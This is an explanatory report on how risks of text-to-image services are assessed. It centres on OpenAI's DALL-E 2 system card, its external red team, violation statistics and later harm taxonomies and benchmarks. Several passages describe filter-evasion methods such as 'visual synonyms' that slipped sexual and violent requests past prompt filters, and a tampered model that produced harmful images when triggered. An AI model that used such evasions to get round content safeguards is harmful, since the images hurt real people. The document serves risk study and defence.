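# Assessing the Risks of Text-to-Image Generators

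## What is being assessed, and what counts as a risk

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning model that produces an image from a written description. In 2022, the output of such models began to approach the quality of photographs and human drawings. By November 2026, people were creating 4 billion images a week with one company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Some generated images do harm, for example by showing a real person in a sexual scene that never took place, passing for news photographs, or repeating a stereotype thousands of times.

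Assessing risk means trying to find out, preferably before release, which harms an image service could cause, how bad and how frequent they would be, and whether the safeguards reduce them enough. Even rare faults matter at high volume. At 4 billion images a week, a fault in one image per million means 4,000 faulty images a week.

### How an image service works

Developers train the model on very large collections of images with captions, many of them gathered from the web. One open collection, LAION-5B, holds more than five billion image-caption pairs. The model learns from such pairs which visual patterns go with which words, including associations nobody intended to teach it. If most captioned photographs of nurses show women, most generated nurses will probably be women too.

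Text-to-image generators commonly work in one of two ways. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time, guided by a numerical encoding of the text, until a picture is left. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, meaning that it builds the image piece by piece and predicts each piece from the text and the pieces already made. Both methods involve chance, so the same words give a different picture each time. An assessor therefore cannot inspect every output in advance and can only test a sample, and one harmless result is weak evidence that the next hundred will be harmless.

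The text that a user submits, sometimes together with an uploaded image, is the prompt. Between the prompt and the finished picture the provider places a series of checks, which compare what comes in and what goes out with its content policy, the written rules on which images users may not request and the service may not produce. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, sets out one such series in detail. (A system card is a developer's published account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards.)

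A language model first checks each request against the policy and rejects those that break it. Requests that pass go to the image system, where a second model, a monitor trained to reason about intent and policy, examines all the supplied text and images together, because an innocent photograph and an innocent-looking instruction can combine to make a malicious edit. The image model generates a picture only after this check. The monitor then examines the picture, and the user sees it only if it passes.

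When someone writes a prompt to obtain a forbidden image, the model may produce something harmless anyway, one of the checks may stop the process, or the forbidden image may reach the user.

### The model and the service

The model generates the picture. The public uses a service, or system, which combines the model with filters, a user interface, access rules and monitoring. Services that use the same model can behave differently. In late 2023, for example, DALL-E 3 ran in both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. Within days of the launch, Microsoft had reportedly tightened its filters so much that they blocked images from some of Bing's own suggested prompts. A test of one service would not have predicted the other's refusals, so an assessment that names only the model is incomplete.

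The distinction matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer. The provider of a hosted service keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can quickly change a filter, suspend an account or withdraw the model. With a downloaded model, the user decides which checks to run, if any. The developer's only remaining safeguards are those that shaped the model itself, such as the removal of sexual and violent pictures from its training data.

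Even that may not last, because since August 2022 users have been able to teach such models a new subject from a small set of pictures. The model in circulation may therefore be able to depict things that the tested model could not. Some models are available both as a paid service and as a download. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, a comparison site's ranking, lists Ideogram 4.0 with a price per thousand images and also as a model with open weights. An assessor would learn almost nothing about the downloaded copy from testing the paid service's filters.

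### Six terms and one example

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) takes two definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Harm is "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests", and risk is "the magnitude and likelihood of harm". Assessors need four more terms to apply these definitions, and one invented case can show how all six relate.

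Suppose a service lets people upload a photograph and have it altered. A parent with a grudge uploads a teacher's portrait from the school website and asks for a realistic image of police leading the teacher away in handcuffs.

The hazard is the source of possible harm, which here is the service's ability to put a recognisable person into a convincing scene that never happened. The hazard exists whether or not anybody uses that ability.

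The harm is what happens to the teacher after other parents see the picture, perhaps a suspension from work and months of suspicion. If the parent deletes the picture without showing it to anyone, there was a hazard but not this harm.

Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. Some of the classifications Li and colleagues review take into account how many people or institutions a harm affects and whether it is reversible. The handcuffs picture mainly harms one person, but the harm is hard to undo because copies keep circulating after the school has cleared the teacher.

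Likelihood is how often the harm is expected to occur, and it must be stated per prompt, per image or per period. Suppose one request in a million is for a picture of this kind. OpenAI says it generates more than half a billion images a day, so a service of that size would receive roughly 500 such requests daily, assuming one image per request. If the service fulfilled them all and one picture in ten caused harm, the likelihood would be 50 cases a day, or one per ten million images.

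Risk is the severity of a harm taken together with its likelihood, for example 50 people a day suffering serious and lasting damage to their reputation. The section on risk matrices covers how assessors combine the two into a rating.

Residual risk is the risk that remains when the safeguards are working. In OpenAI's test of the larger Images 2.5 model, 1.09% of the prompts designed to elicit forbidden images produced one that the safeguards would have let through. If the same share held for the handcuffs pictures, about five of the 500 would get through each day, and a teacher would be harmed about every two days. Each case would be just as severe as before, since this kind of safeguard changes only how often the harm occurs.

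Two cautions apply to that last figure. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts and warns that the results do not show how often such prompts arise in ordinary use. The 1.09% is therefore a rate per hostile prompt, and reading it as the share of all images that break the rules would greatly overstate the problem. However, people who get past the checks are likely to be persistent, and persistent people are probably more inclined to spread what they make, so the assumption that one picture in ten does damage could be too low for the pictures that remain.

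The teacher in the example never used the service, and this appears to be typical. Li and colleagues examined 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI of all kinds, including image generators, and found that most of them harmed people who had not interacted with the system. By contrast, they note that an earlier analysis of 639 incidents across AI in general found that the person harmed was usually the user. The proportions in their study are rough because it relies on reports from the press and volunteers, which seldom cover harms that build up slowly. The finding is still a good reason not to rely on user complaints as a measure of harm, since a user whose request harms someone else, like the parent who asked for the handcuffs picture, has no reason to complain.

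### Bias, misuse and content policy failure

The problems of image services fall into three groups, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

Bias is a systematic skew in how the images portray groups of people. It causes representational harm, which means portraying a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way, or leaving it out. Bias usually shows only in a set of images. If a prompt for a chief executive doesn't mention sex, one picture of a man is not evidence of bias, but ninety-five men in a hundred pictures are strong evidence. OpenAI had to deal with this kind of skew in DALL-E 2.

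Misuse is the deliberate use of the service to produce or spread harmful images. Because it depends on what a person does, the image alone may not reveal it. A realistic image of a flooded street can cause panic when somebody posts it as news, even if the image breaks no rule.

A content policy failure is an image that breaks the provider's own policy and still reaches a user. Assessors can identify one by checking a single image against the written policy. A failure can occur without anyone intending harm. For example, a user who wants a battle scene for a history lesson may receive gore that the policy forbids. What counts as a failure also depends on the provider, because an image that breaks one company's policy may be allowed under another's.

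One image can belong to all three groups. Suppose a campaigner against a planned refugee shelter asks for a picture of its future residents, and the model adds knives and menacing faces that the prompt did not mention. The image breaks the provider's rule against hateful images, but the final check misses it, and the campaigner prints it on 5,000 leaflets. If the model regularly adds such details for prompts like this, it is biased. Letting the image through is a content policy failure, and printing the leaflets is misuse.

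An assessor who adds up the three groups would count this picture three times, but filing it only under misuse would leave the model's contribution unexamined. Li and colleagues faced the same problem and recorded every type of failure that contributed to an incident, which seems right here too.

Published assessments do not cover the groups evenly. In its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI reports results for categories of its own policy: sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, wrongdoing and a mix of other content. The card contains no measurement of bias.

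### The models, from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022, initially for selected users. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public that August, and OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list in September. DALL-E 3 reached paying ChatGPT users in October 2023. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with the image generator built into GPT-4o, which could produce photorealistic pictures, transform uploaded ones and write legible text. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which has a mode that can search the web, followed on 21 April 2026. Images 2.5 came out on 8 September and Images 2.6, which also makes short animations, on 4 November.

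New abilities create new risks. DALL-E 2 mostly rendered text as gibberish, so there was little reason to test for forged receipts in 2022, but there is now. OpenAI writes that the greater realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images of real people, places or events.

The early models are gone from OpenAI's services. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company notified developers on 14 November 2025 and removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026 from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reported that a DALL-E tool inside ChatGPT would close at the end of August. OpenAI now retires models faster. It plans to shut down the API version of Images 2.0 on 10 February 2027, less than ten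 months after its release. An assessment therefore has to name the exact version it tested, and it goes out of date quickly. People can still use the copies of Stable Diffusion they downloaded in 2022, because nobody can recall them.

Other developers offer many models. Google's are called Nano Banana. *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 8 December 2026) presents the successor to version 2.1. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis also listed xAI's Grok Imagine, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite, Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.0 Pro and Wan 2.7, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, Luma's UNI 1, Recraft V4.1 and HiDream-O1-Image.

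### The steps of an assessment

According to Li and colleagues, identifying and prioritising risks are critical steps in NIST's guidance on managing AI risk.

1. The assessors fix what they are assessing: the version of the model, the filters around it, the people who will have access and the uses the provider expects.
2. They list the harms that the service could cause, to its users and to everyone else.
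3. They organise adversarial tests, known as red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the service fail.
4. They generate large sets of images from neutral prompts and measure how the service portrays different groups.
5. They measure how many forbidden images the safeguards miss, and how many permitted requests the safeguards block.
6. They rate each remaining risk by its severity and its likelihood.
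7. The provider decides whether to release the service, to restrict it, or to hold it back until the safeguards improve.
8. After release, the assessors compare their ratings with what users actually do and correct the ratings that were wrong.

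## How DALL-E 2 was assessed in 2022

OpenAI published its assessment of DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022, the day it announced the model. Five employees, Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry, wrote the document, *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations*, and posted it on GitHub. It was the system card for the preview, the limited first release of the service. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) date the start of the company's regular use of outside testers to DALL-E 2.

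### What the card covered

Mishkin and colleagues assessed the whole service as it stood on the day of the announcement, including its filters, monitoring and access rules. Users could generate pictures from a text description, ask for variations on a picture, or use inpainting, which replaces part of an existing image with something the user describes. Inpainting made several risks more serious because a user could start from a photograph of a real person.

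The card covers risks but not benefits, as Mishkin and colleagues stated. This was a reasonable limit, but it means nobody can judge from the card alone whether OpenAI was right to release DALL-E 2.

OpenAI also called the analysis preliminary, as Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reported. The final model had only recently finished training, and the testers had spent most of their time on earlier versions, so some findings may have been out of date when they were published. They could have overstated the risks, since a new filter might have closed a gap the testers found, or understated them, since a better model might have drawn a forbidden scene more convincingly than the version they tested.

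### The outside testers

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 external researchers to red-team DALL-E 2, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI's staff had already listed likely risks, such as bias, disinformation and explicit content, and picked people who had researched or worked in those areas. One reason for relying on people at this stage, according to Ahmad and colleagues, is that inpainting was a new way of using such a system, and new features do not yet have reliable standard tests.

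Experts in known risks can examine those risks thoroughly, but choosing testers this way is a poor method of discovering others. Most of the testers were also highly educated and came from English-speaking Western countries, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledged, as the AI site TOPBOTS noted. This matters a good deal for pictures, because a tester from Toronto can see at once that every generated lawyer is a man, but would probably not notice that a picture of a Tamil funeral is wrong or insulting.

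The testers discussed the system with OpenAI's staff and with each other, used the preview site directly, and wrote prompts that OpenAI ran in bulk with the prompt filter switched off. Testing without the filter shows what the model can draw, and testing with it shows what a determined user could obtain.

Without access to the training data, the testers could establish that the model drew nurses as women, but not whether the pattern came from the captions, the choice of photographs or OpenAI's own filtering. They also could not properly test for copying, because a near-duplicate of someone's photograph looks like any other generated picture unless the tester can search the collection the photograph came from.

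OpenAI offered to pay the testers and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Both are understandable for an unreleased product, but they meant the public learned of the findings mainly through a summary by OpenAI's employees. The company's later account of the exercise has the same weakness, since Mishkin and Ahmad are among the four people who wrote it.

### Explicit content

Mishkin and colleagues used "explicit" to cover sexual, hateful and violent images. OpenAI had removed many sexual and violent images from the training data, but the model could still produce such images, and users could get around the filter on prompts.

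The clearest case in which outside testing changed DALL-E 2 involved visual synonyms, which are harmless words or phrases for things that look like something forbidden. They can pass a filter that checks only the wording. Ahmad and colleagues report that the testers found a category of visual synonyms that defeated the defences against sexual images, and that OpenAI strengthened those defences before launch.

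Filtering prompts for forbidden words did not solve the problem. The published DALL-E 2 card still included a working visual synonym for a violent scene, which TOPBOTS reproduced. TOPBOTS also explained that a list of forbidden words will always be incomplete because many different captions can describe the same picture. The problem persisted in the next model, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* discusses it again. A more promising defence is to examine the finished picture, as OpenAI's monitor for Images 2.5 does.

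The card also covers forbidden images that appear in response to an innocent request, which Mishkin and colleagues called spurious content. They had found only a few cases and wanted much more testing before concluding that the problem was small. An assessor should count such cases separately from deliberate evasion, because suspending accounts, a sensible response to evasion, would be unfair to users who made innocent requests.

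### Bias and representation

The card's findings on bias were its most concrete, because the bias was visible in the sample pictures. When a prompt didn't specify who should appear, DALL-E 2 tended to show white people and Western settings. Vice reported that a request for a chief executive produced only white-looking men in business suits, while "nurse" and "personal assistant" produced women.

Mishkin and colleagues distinguished several harms. A model can reinforce a stereotype, leave out or demean a group, or draw some people less well than others. These harms need different tests, since a model might show equal numbers of men and women as doctors and still draw dark skin badly.

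The sample pictures show that the skew existed, but not how large it was. A panel of ten male executives might come from a model that shows men 80% or 99% of the time. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told Vox that the field had no agreed standards for measuring this kind of skew, so OpenAI had no ready-made test to run.

The card also covers harm that the safeguards themselves cause. Removing sexual images from the training data had led the model to draw fewer women overall. Filters could also treat some groups worse, for example by blocking prompts from people with disabilities or mental health conditions more often than other people's. Someone who wants a picture about living with self-harm scars may have their prompt blocked by a filter meant to protect people like them. Even a careful count of forbidden images would not include these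 blocked prompts.

The researcher Mike Cook found the wording of that passage bizarrely detached, as though nobody had decided to build the system. TOPBOTS agreed and made a similar complaint about the whole document, arguing that OpenAI's employees had described the problems as if other people were responsible for fixing them. The criticism is partly fair. OpenAI had adopted several safeguards, but the card's discussion of bias describes problems far more than it offers remedies.

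### Harassment and exploitation

One of the main concerns for Mishkin and colleagues was that people could use DALL-E 2 to target individuals, especially through inpainting. A user could upload a photograph of someone, add or remove people or objects, and use the result to threaten or bully that person. OpenAI's content policy prohibited this.

The rules and filters protected people only inside OpenAI's service. Somebody could generate a harmless-looking scene there and then add a real person's face with other software. A provider that estimates harassment from its own logs will miss these cases, even though its model supplied most of the picture.

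The card's evidence in this area consists of demonstrations that such edits were possible. It documents no actual victims, which is unsurprising because the service had not yet opened. The demonstrations established the hazard but not how likely it was to cause harm.

### Disinformation

DALL-E 2 could produce believable scenes of events that never happened, such as a building on fire. TOPBOTS observed that existing deepfake tools may have been better at faces, but that DALL-E 2 could handle almost any setting. It also pointed out that people already had many other ways to fake a picture. An assessor should therefore ask how much a new service adds, either by making fakes cheaper, faster or more convincing, or by letting people make them who could not before. The card shows that DALL-E 2 could produce such scenes, but not how much it added to existing tools.

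Mishkin and colleagues also worried that image generators could change how people judge the authenticity of all pictures. A politician photographed taking a bribe might claim that the photograph was generated, and more people might believe the claim. No single generated picture causes this harm, so checking pictures individually would not detect it. Measuring it would require something like repeated surveys of how much people trust photographs.

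### Copyright and economic effects

DALL-E 2 could draw trademarked logos and copyrighted characters. OpenAI had not decided how to handle this when it published the model's system card. The options it listed included permitting such images as fair use, filtering them, and making arrangements with the owners.

DALL-E 2 also sometimes reproduced a training image instead of making a new one. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, this happened with images that appeared many times in the training data, and the company dealt with it by removing images that closely resembled others. Only OpenAI could find this cause, because the outside testers had no access to the training data.

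It was also unclear who owns a generated picture. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), an academic overview that draws on the card, leaves open whether the creator is the person who wrote the prompt or the engineer who built the model.

Mishkin and colleagues could only forecast the model's economic effects, because the preview was non-commercial and there were no sales or lost commissions to examine. They expected that DALL-E 2 might take work from designers, photographers, models, editors and artists, while also making new kinds of art possible. But they noted that early access had an immediate effect, since it let some people build skills and an audience before anyone else. Ahmad and colleagues later acknowledged the same problem with red teams, whose members may gain an unfair advantage in research or business from seeing a model first.

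### Risks without ratings

Mishkin and colleagues published no severity or likelihood ratings for any of these risks. The card describes what could happen, gives examples and explains the safeguards. Its most common claim is of the form "this could be used to", which identifies a hazard without estimating how often the harm will occur.

A single generated example in the system card proves that the tested version could produce that kind of picture. The card also shows which dangers OpenAI's staff knew about in April 2022, so the company could not later claim to be surprised by stereotyped images of executives or by visual synonyms.

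The card lacks numbers, however, so a reader can't rank the risks or work out how much risk remains after the safeguards. The space each risk receives is a bad guide to its importance, since it may only reflect how many of the testers specialised in it. The card would read much the same whether a safeguard blocked half of all attempts at some forbidden image or 99% of them. Later assessors also had no baseline. Someone who found in 2023 that an evasion technique worked on DALL-E 3 in two attempts out of a hundred could not say whether that was an improvement on DALL-E 2.

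OpenAI may have rated the risks internally. Ahmad and colleagues write that the company's testers usually record a risk level for each finding, such as low, medium or high, but they do not say whether the DALL-E 2 testers did. Three of the card's five authors also helped write a hazard analysis framework for code-writing models that year, so they were familiar with the idea of structured ratings.

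Leaving the numbers out can reasonably be defended, because before launch OpenAI had no data on how the public would use the service, and a precise likelihood would have been a guess that looked like a measurement. But OpenAI could still have ranked the harms by severity, which does not depend on usage data, and stated that their frequency was unknown.

### The testers' advice and the staged release

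Vox reported that OpenAI followed one of the red team's main recommendations, which was to restrict the first release to trusted users. About 400 people received access at first: OpenAI employees and board members, and academics and artists the company had selected. They could use the service only for non-commercial purposes.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 more cautiously than GPT-3, its earlier text generator. It had let selected businesses build commercial products with GPT-3 while scholars were still studying the model's bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had told Vox the previous year that this practice might have to change for future models.

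Restricting access makes misuse less likely because fewer people can attempt it, and those who do are easier to identify and remove. The protection weakens with every new group of users, so it is a temporary measure that allows time to improve the other safeguards.

Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, defended the preview by saying that developers can't predict everything and need to learn from real use. Vox was not convinced, because many of the problems were already known. Brundage also told Vox that some colleagues wanted to release the model because competitors were catching up. The technology writer Arthur Holland Michel, quoted by TOPBOTS, asked why OpenAI had announced the system when it had no clear idea how to prevent the harm.

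The critics have the better case on bias, since OpenAI's staff could have generated a thousand images of executives themselves and did not need the public to find the skew. Misuse is harder to find internally, because 23 specialists cannot think of everything that thousands of users will try. But 400 selected people are a poor sample of the public, because the users a company trusts are the least likely to behave like the ones it worries about.

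OpenAI also asked early users not to share realistic pictures that included faces. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) wrote that the company believed this had been effective in limiting harm, but gave no evidence. The model could still generate faces, so the restriction worked only if users complied.

OpenAI later replaced this rule with technical checks. Vice reported on an email that allowed testers to share realistic faces of people who do not exist, and OpenAI attributed the change to two new safety measures. By July, according to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the service rejected both uploads that contained realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of public figures. The check on uploads did more for private individuals, because a model that has never learned what they look like usually needs a photograph to depict them.

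OpenAI widened access in steps, announcing on 18 May that it would add up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list and starting to invite a million people in July. It wrote that the new safeguards had given it the confidence to invite more people. But it had not published a target that the safeguards had to meet first, so outsiders could not check whether any step came too early.

### The May 2022 figures

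The May announcement included the first numbers on violations. Jang wrote that users had created more than 3 million images. Less than 0.05% of the images that users had downloaded or publicly shared were flagged as possible violations of the content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, and the confirmed cases led to account deactivations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* concluded from these percentages that 450 images had broken the rules. It took 0.05% of 3 million, which is 1,500 flagged images, and then 30% of those.

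The Decoder's arithmetic is correct, but it applied OpenAI's 0.05% to every image that users had created, when the figure referred to downloaded or shared images. People who use an image generator typically make many pictures and keep a few. OpenAI did not publish the proportion of images that users downloaded or shared, so the table shows the count for several assumed proportions.

| Assumed share of the 3 million images that users downloaded or shared | Images in that group | Flagged images | Confirmed violations |
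|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000,000 | under 1,500 | under about 450 |
| 50% | 1,500,000 | under 750 | under about 225 |
| 10% | 300,000 | under 150 | under about 45 |

The figure of 450 is correct only if users downloaded or shared every image and the flagging rate was exactly 0.05%, although Jang put it below that. It is therefore an upper limit on confirmed flags, though slightly imprecise because "more than 3 million" and "about 30%" are both rounded. The true count was probably much lower.

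The number of forbidden images could still have been high, because the figures include only flagged images, meaning those that somebody or something noticed. Suppose reviewers confirmed 45 violations. If flagging caught nine in ten of the forbidden images that users downloaded or shared, there were 50 in total. If it caught one in ten, there were 450, and if it caught one in a hundred, there were 4,500. OpenAI's announcement is equally consistent with all three totals.

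The 30% confirmation rate doesn't help to choose between them. It measures how often a flag was right, which is mainly useful for planning the reviewers' workload. A cautious detector that flags only the most blatant pictures could have a confirmation rate of 95% and still miss nearly all the pictures it should flag.

To find out what the flags missed, OpenAI would have needed people to review a large random sample of unflagged images. If reviewers found no violations in 20,000 such images, they could say with 95% confidence that the share of missed violations was below about 0.015%. The May figures allow a confirmed rate of up to the same 0.015% (30% of 0.05%), so there could still have been as many missed violations as confirmed ones.

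The published rate excludes images that users neither downloaded nor shared. The users who generated these images still saw them, so a forbidden image among them would count as a content policy failure. But it would be less likely to harm anyone else, so OpenAI had some reason to concentrate on images that left the service.

It is also unclear how serious the confirmed violations were, because the policy was very broad. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's moderation, describes a first attempt to use DALL-E 2 in late July 2022, when the service refused a request for a painting of a crucified pope in the manner of Francis Bacon. The refusal listed eleven forbidden categories, including spam, politics and health as well as hate, violence and sexual content. If the policy was equally broad in May, the forty-five violations could all have been campaign posters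 or all sexual images of real people, and the published rate would have been the same.

The same message told the user only that the request "may not" comply with the policy, but warned that further violations might lead to automatic suspension. Such a warning probably discourages some permitted requests as well as rule-breaking. The May rate also comes from users whom OpenAI had selected, who had agreed to the rules and had an account to lose, so it is not a reliable estimate for a service open to everyone.

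## Listing the possible harms

Testers are unlikely to find a harm that nobody told them to look for, so the list of possible harms largely determines what an assessment can discover. OpenAI's staff based their list for DALL-E 2 mainly on risks they already knew about. An assessor today can start from published research, providers' content policies, public standards or reports of past incidents. Google combined ethics and safety research with internal red-team results and real incidents for one of its image models, according to the technical report *Imagen 3* (2024). Combining sources is sensible because each one misses some harms.

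### Harms in published research

Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, started from eight papers, searched outwards from them and identified 22 risks in three categories. They called a risk "anticipated" if researchers had predicted it and "observed" if someone had studied it empirically. Seven of the 22 had not been studied empirically.

| Category | Risks with at least one empirical study in 2023 | Risks with none |
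|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and exclusion | Cultural and racial bias; gender and sexuality bias; class bias; disability bias; loss of work for creatives; job replacement | Religious bias and ageism; dialect bias; pre-release moderation |
| Harmful misuse | Sexual images; sexualised images of children; privacy infringement; copyright infringement | Violent or taboo content; cybersecurity threats |
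| Misinformation and disinformation | Likeness reproduction; misleading harmful content; detection and classification bias; polarisation; socio-political instability | Fraud and scams; miscommunication |

The label "pre-release moderation" refers to the psychological harm to workers who check disturbing outputs before a model is released. "Detection and classification bias" means that tools for spotting fakes work less well for some groups of people. "Miscommunication" covers pictures whose gestures or signs mean something different in another culture.

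By separating anticipated risks from observed ones, an assessor can see where evidence exists, where it is still needed, and how well experts predict harms. For six of the observed risks, including class bias, disability bias and privacy infringement, Bird and colleagues cite no earlier prediction. Copyright infringement shouldn't be among the six, since the DALL-E 2 card discussed it in 2022, but the other five suggest that a list based on prediction alone will have gaps.

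The boundary is blurry, however. Under violent or taboo content, Bird and colleagues list one actual experiment as a prediction. In it, researchers tampered with part of a model so that it produced harmful images when triggered. "No empirical study" is therefore best read as "very little evidence".

Bird and colleagues also recorded which of six groups each risk affects: developers, users, regulators, data sources (the people who made the training images), data subjects (the people who appear in them) and affected parties (anyone else whom the output influences). This is probably the most useful part of their work for an assessor, because someone who thinks only about users and the people shown in generated pictures would probably forget a patient whose medical photograph ended up in a training collection.

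### What researchers have tested since

Researchers have since produced evidence on five of the seven neglected entries. On religion, *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that around 83% of images generated from neutral religious prompts, such as a request for a place of worship, were associated with Christianity. On age, Google generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and found that 86% of people who looked female looked under 35, compared with 60% of those who looked male. *DialectGen* (2025) found that image models performed up to 38.63% worse on prompts containing dialect. There are now large tests of violent content too, including one described below.

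The evidence on fraud and cybersecurity seems contradictory at first. Google tested whether Imagen 3 could help with scams, for example by producing fake login pages, credentials and signatures. It found no evidence of dangerous capabilities beyond what criminals could already do with other image generators or an image search. Two years later, *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) sent 669 harmful requests to 11 image generators, which refused 2.45% of them on average. GPT Image 2 had the highest refusal rate, at 5.38%.

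Google tested how much its model added to existing tools, while Zhu and colleagues tested whether generators would refuse and how usable the results were. A service can fail the second test badly and still add little to what a forger already has. But generators in 2026 are much better at text and layout than they were in 2024, so Google's finding is too old to support a claim that today's services add nothing.

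Zhu and colleagues, like the testers of DALL-E 2, demonstrated hazards and documented no actual victims.

The two remaining entries, harm to moderators and miscommunication, are hard to study by generating pictures. An assessor would need to interview the workers who review the images, or ask people in several countries what a picture means to them.

### Harms in the providers' rules

Many test collections start from what companies prohibit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, read the policies behind DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and those of Microsoft, Meta and Google. They derived six categories with 14 subcategories:

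- pornography (explicit, borderline)
- violence (weapons and conflicts, bloody content)
- disturbing content (terrifying, other)
- illegal activities (theft and robbery, drug crimes, illegal trade, other)
- copyright infringement (logos, cartoon characters)
- political sensitivity (political figures, political metaphor)

A policy-based list has the practical advantage that the policy already defines what counts as a failure. For example, two people looking at the same picture can usually agree on whether it shows a weapon.

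Zhang and colleagues then collected 12,251 prompts. They took the prompts about pornography, violence and disturbing content from earlier datasets. For copyright, they gathered pictures of 203 Disney and Pokémon characters and the logos of 200 companies, and had a language model write prompts based on these images. They also used generated prompts about illegal activities.

A language model rewrote the prompts to make them clearer, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o assigned each prompt to one or more subcategories, and people checked the labels. The researchers then generated four images per prompt using Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded prompts that failed to produce the intended content. They kept 6,432 prompts, each with a written note of what made its images risky.

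They tested eight openly available models by generating two images per prompt and counting the prompt as a success if an automatic detector flagged at least one. The average success rate ranged from 77.4% for PixArt-alpha to 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3. These rates are per hostile prompt and apply to models without a service's filters.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier. This is plausible, because a model that is better at following instructions will also be better at following bad ones. But part of the result comes from how they chose the prompts. They kept only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, then included both models in the test. They also reused the same two random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random starting point, so they were probably regenerating many of the same pictures. The 90.3% for HiDream, another recent model,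 is better evidence for their conclusion because HiDream wasn't used to select the prompts.

The results by category are more useful for drawing up a list. PixArt-alpha produced explicit pornography for only 20.8% of the relevant prompts, but weapons or conflict for 92.8%. If the list had contained only sexual content, the model would have looked fairly safe. Similarly, adding an image filter for sexual content to Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the rate for explicit pornography from 97.6% to 17.2%, but the rate for logos stayed at 73.7%.

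The list is too broad in some places. "Political figures" covers any image of a political leader or public official, so an accurate portrait of Abraham Lincoln for a classroom wall would count as risky. "Bloody content" includes medical pictures. An assessor who copied these definitions would record many legitimate images as failures.

The list by Zhang and colleagues is also too narrow, even as a summary of company rules. It has no separate category for hate, harassment or the sexual abuse of children, although Google, one of the seven providers, lists all three among the policy areas for Imagen 3. The choice of source documents may partly explain these gaps. For Stable Diffusion, Zhang and colleagues used a model card from 2022, and for Meta they used the card for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that doesn't generate images. Checking a merged list line by line against each current policy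 would be safer.

A service's policy may also not match what the service does. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio et al., 2024) found discrepancies between the published safety guidelines and the models' behaviour, which sometimes led to excessive censorship. The list should therefore include harm from wrongly blocked requests, which a policy is unlikely to mention.

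Rules about what a picture shows have a further weakness, which is the main point of FVH-Bench. A fake bank notice contains no blood, nudity or weapons. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort harmful pictures by what they help somebody do:

- carry out a dangerous act
- fabricate evidence
- imitate a website or app
- borrow the authority of an institution
- package harmful material persuasively

Other recent lists have moved some way in this direction. *UniSAFE* (2026), which combines company guidelines with academic benchmarks, has a category for forgery and manipulation.

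### Deliberate misuse and innocent requests

Google divides the content risks of Imagen 3 into two groups. One is intentional misuse, such as making disinformation, fraudulent material or hateful images. The other is unintentional failure on benign requests, including stereotypes and the tendency of some models to oversexualise women and girls.

Two groups of harms are far too few for planning tests, but the split helps a provider avoid suspending users for faults in its model or filters.

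Innocent requests can produce more harmful images than malicious ones. A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2023 reported that four popular models produced unsafe images 15.83% to 50.56% of the time when given harmful prompts, and 0.5% of the time when given harmless ones. Suppose one request in a thousand is malicious. At the highest of those rates, 10,000 requests would yield about five unsafe images from the 10 malicious requests and about 50 from the 9,990 harmless ones. These rates come from older models, and one in a thousand is an assumption, but the comparison shows why an assessor should also list harms that can arise from innocent requests.

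NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its voluntary profile for generative AI, takes a wider view, with 12 risks:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, such as over-reliance on a system or emotional entanglement with it
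- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration (poorly vetted or untraceable parts from other suppliers)

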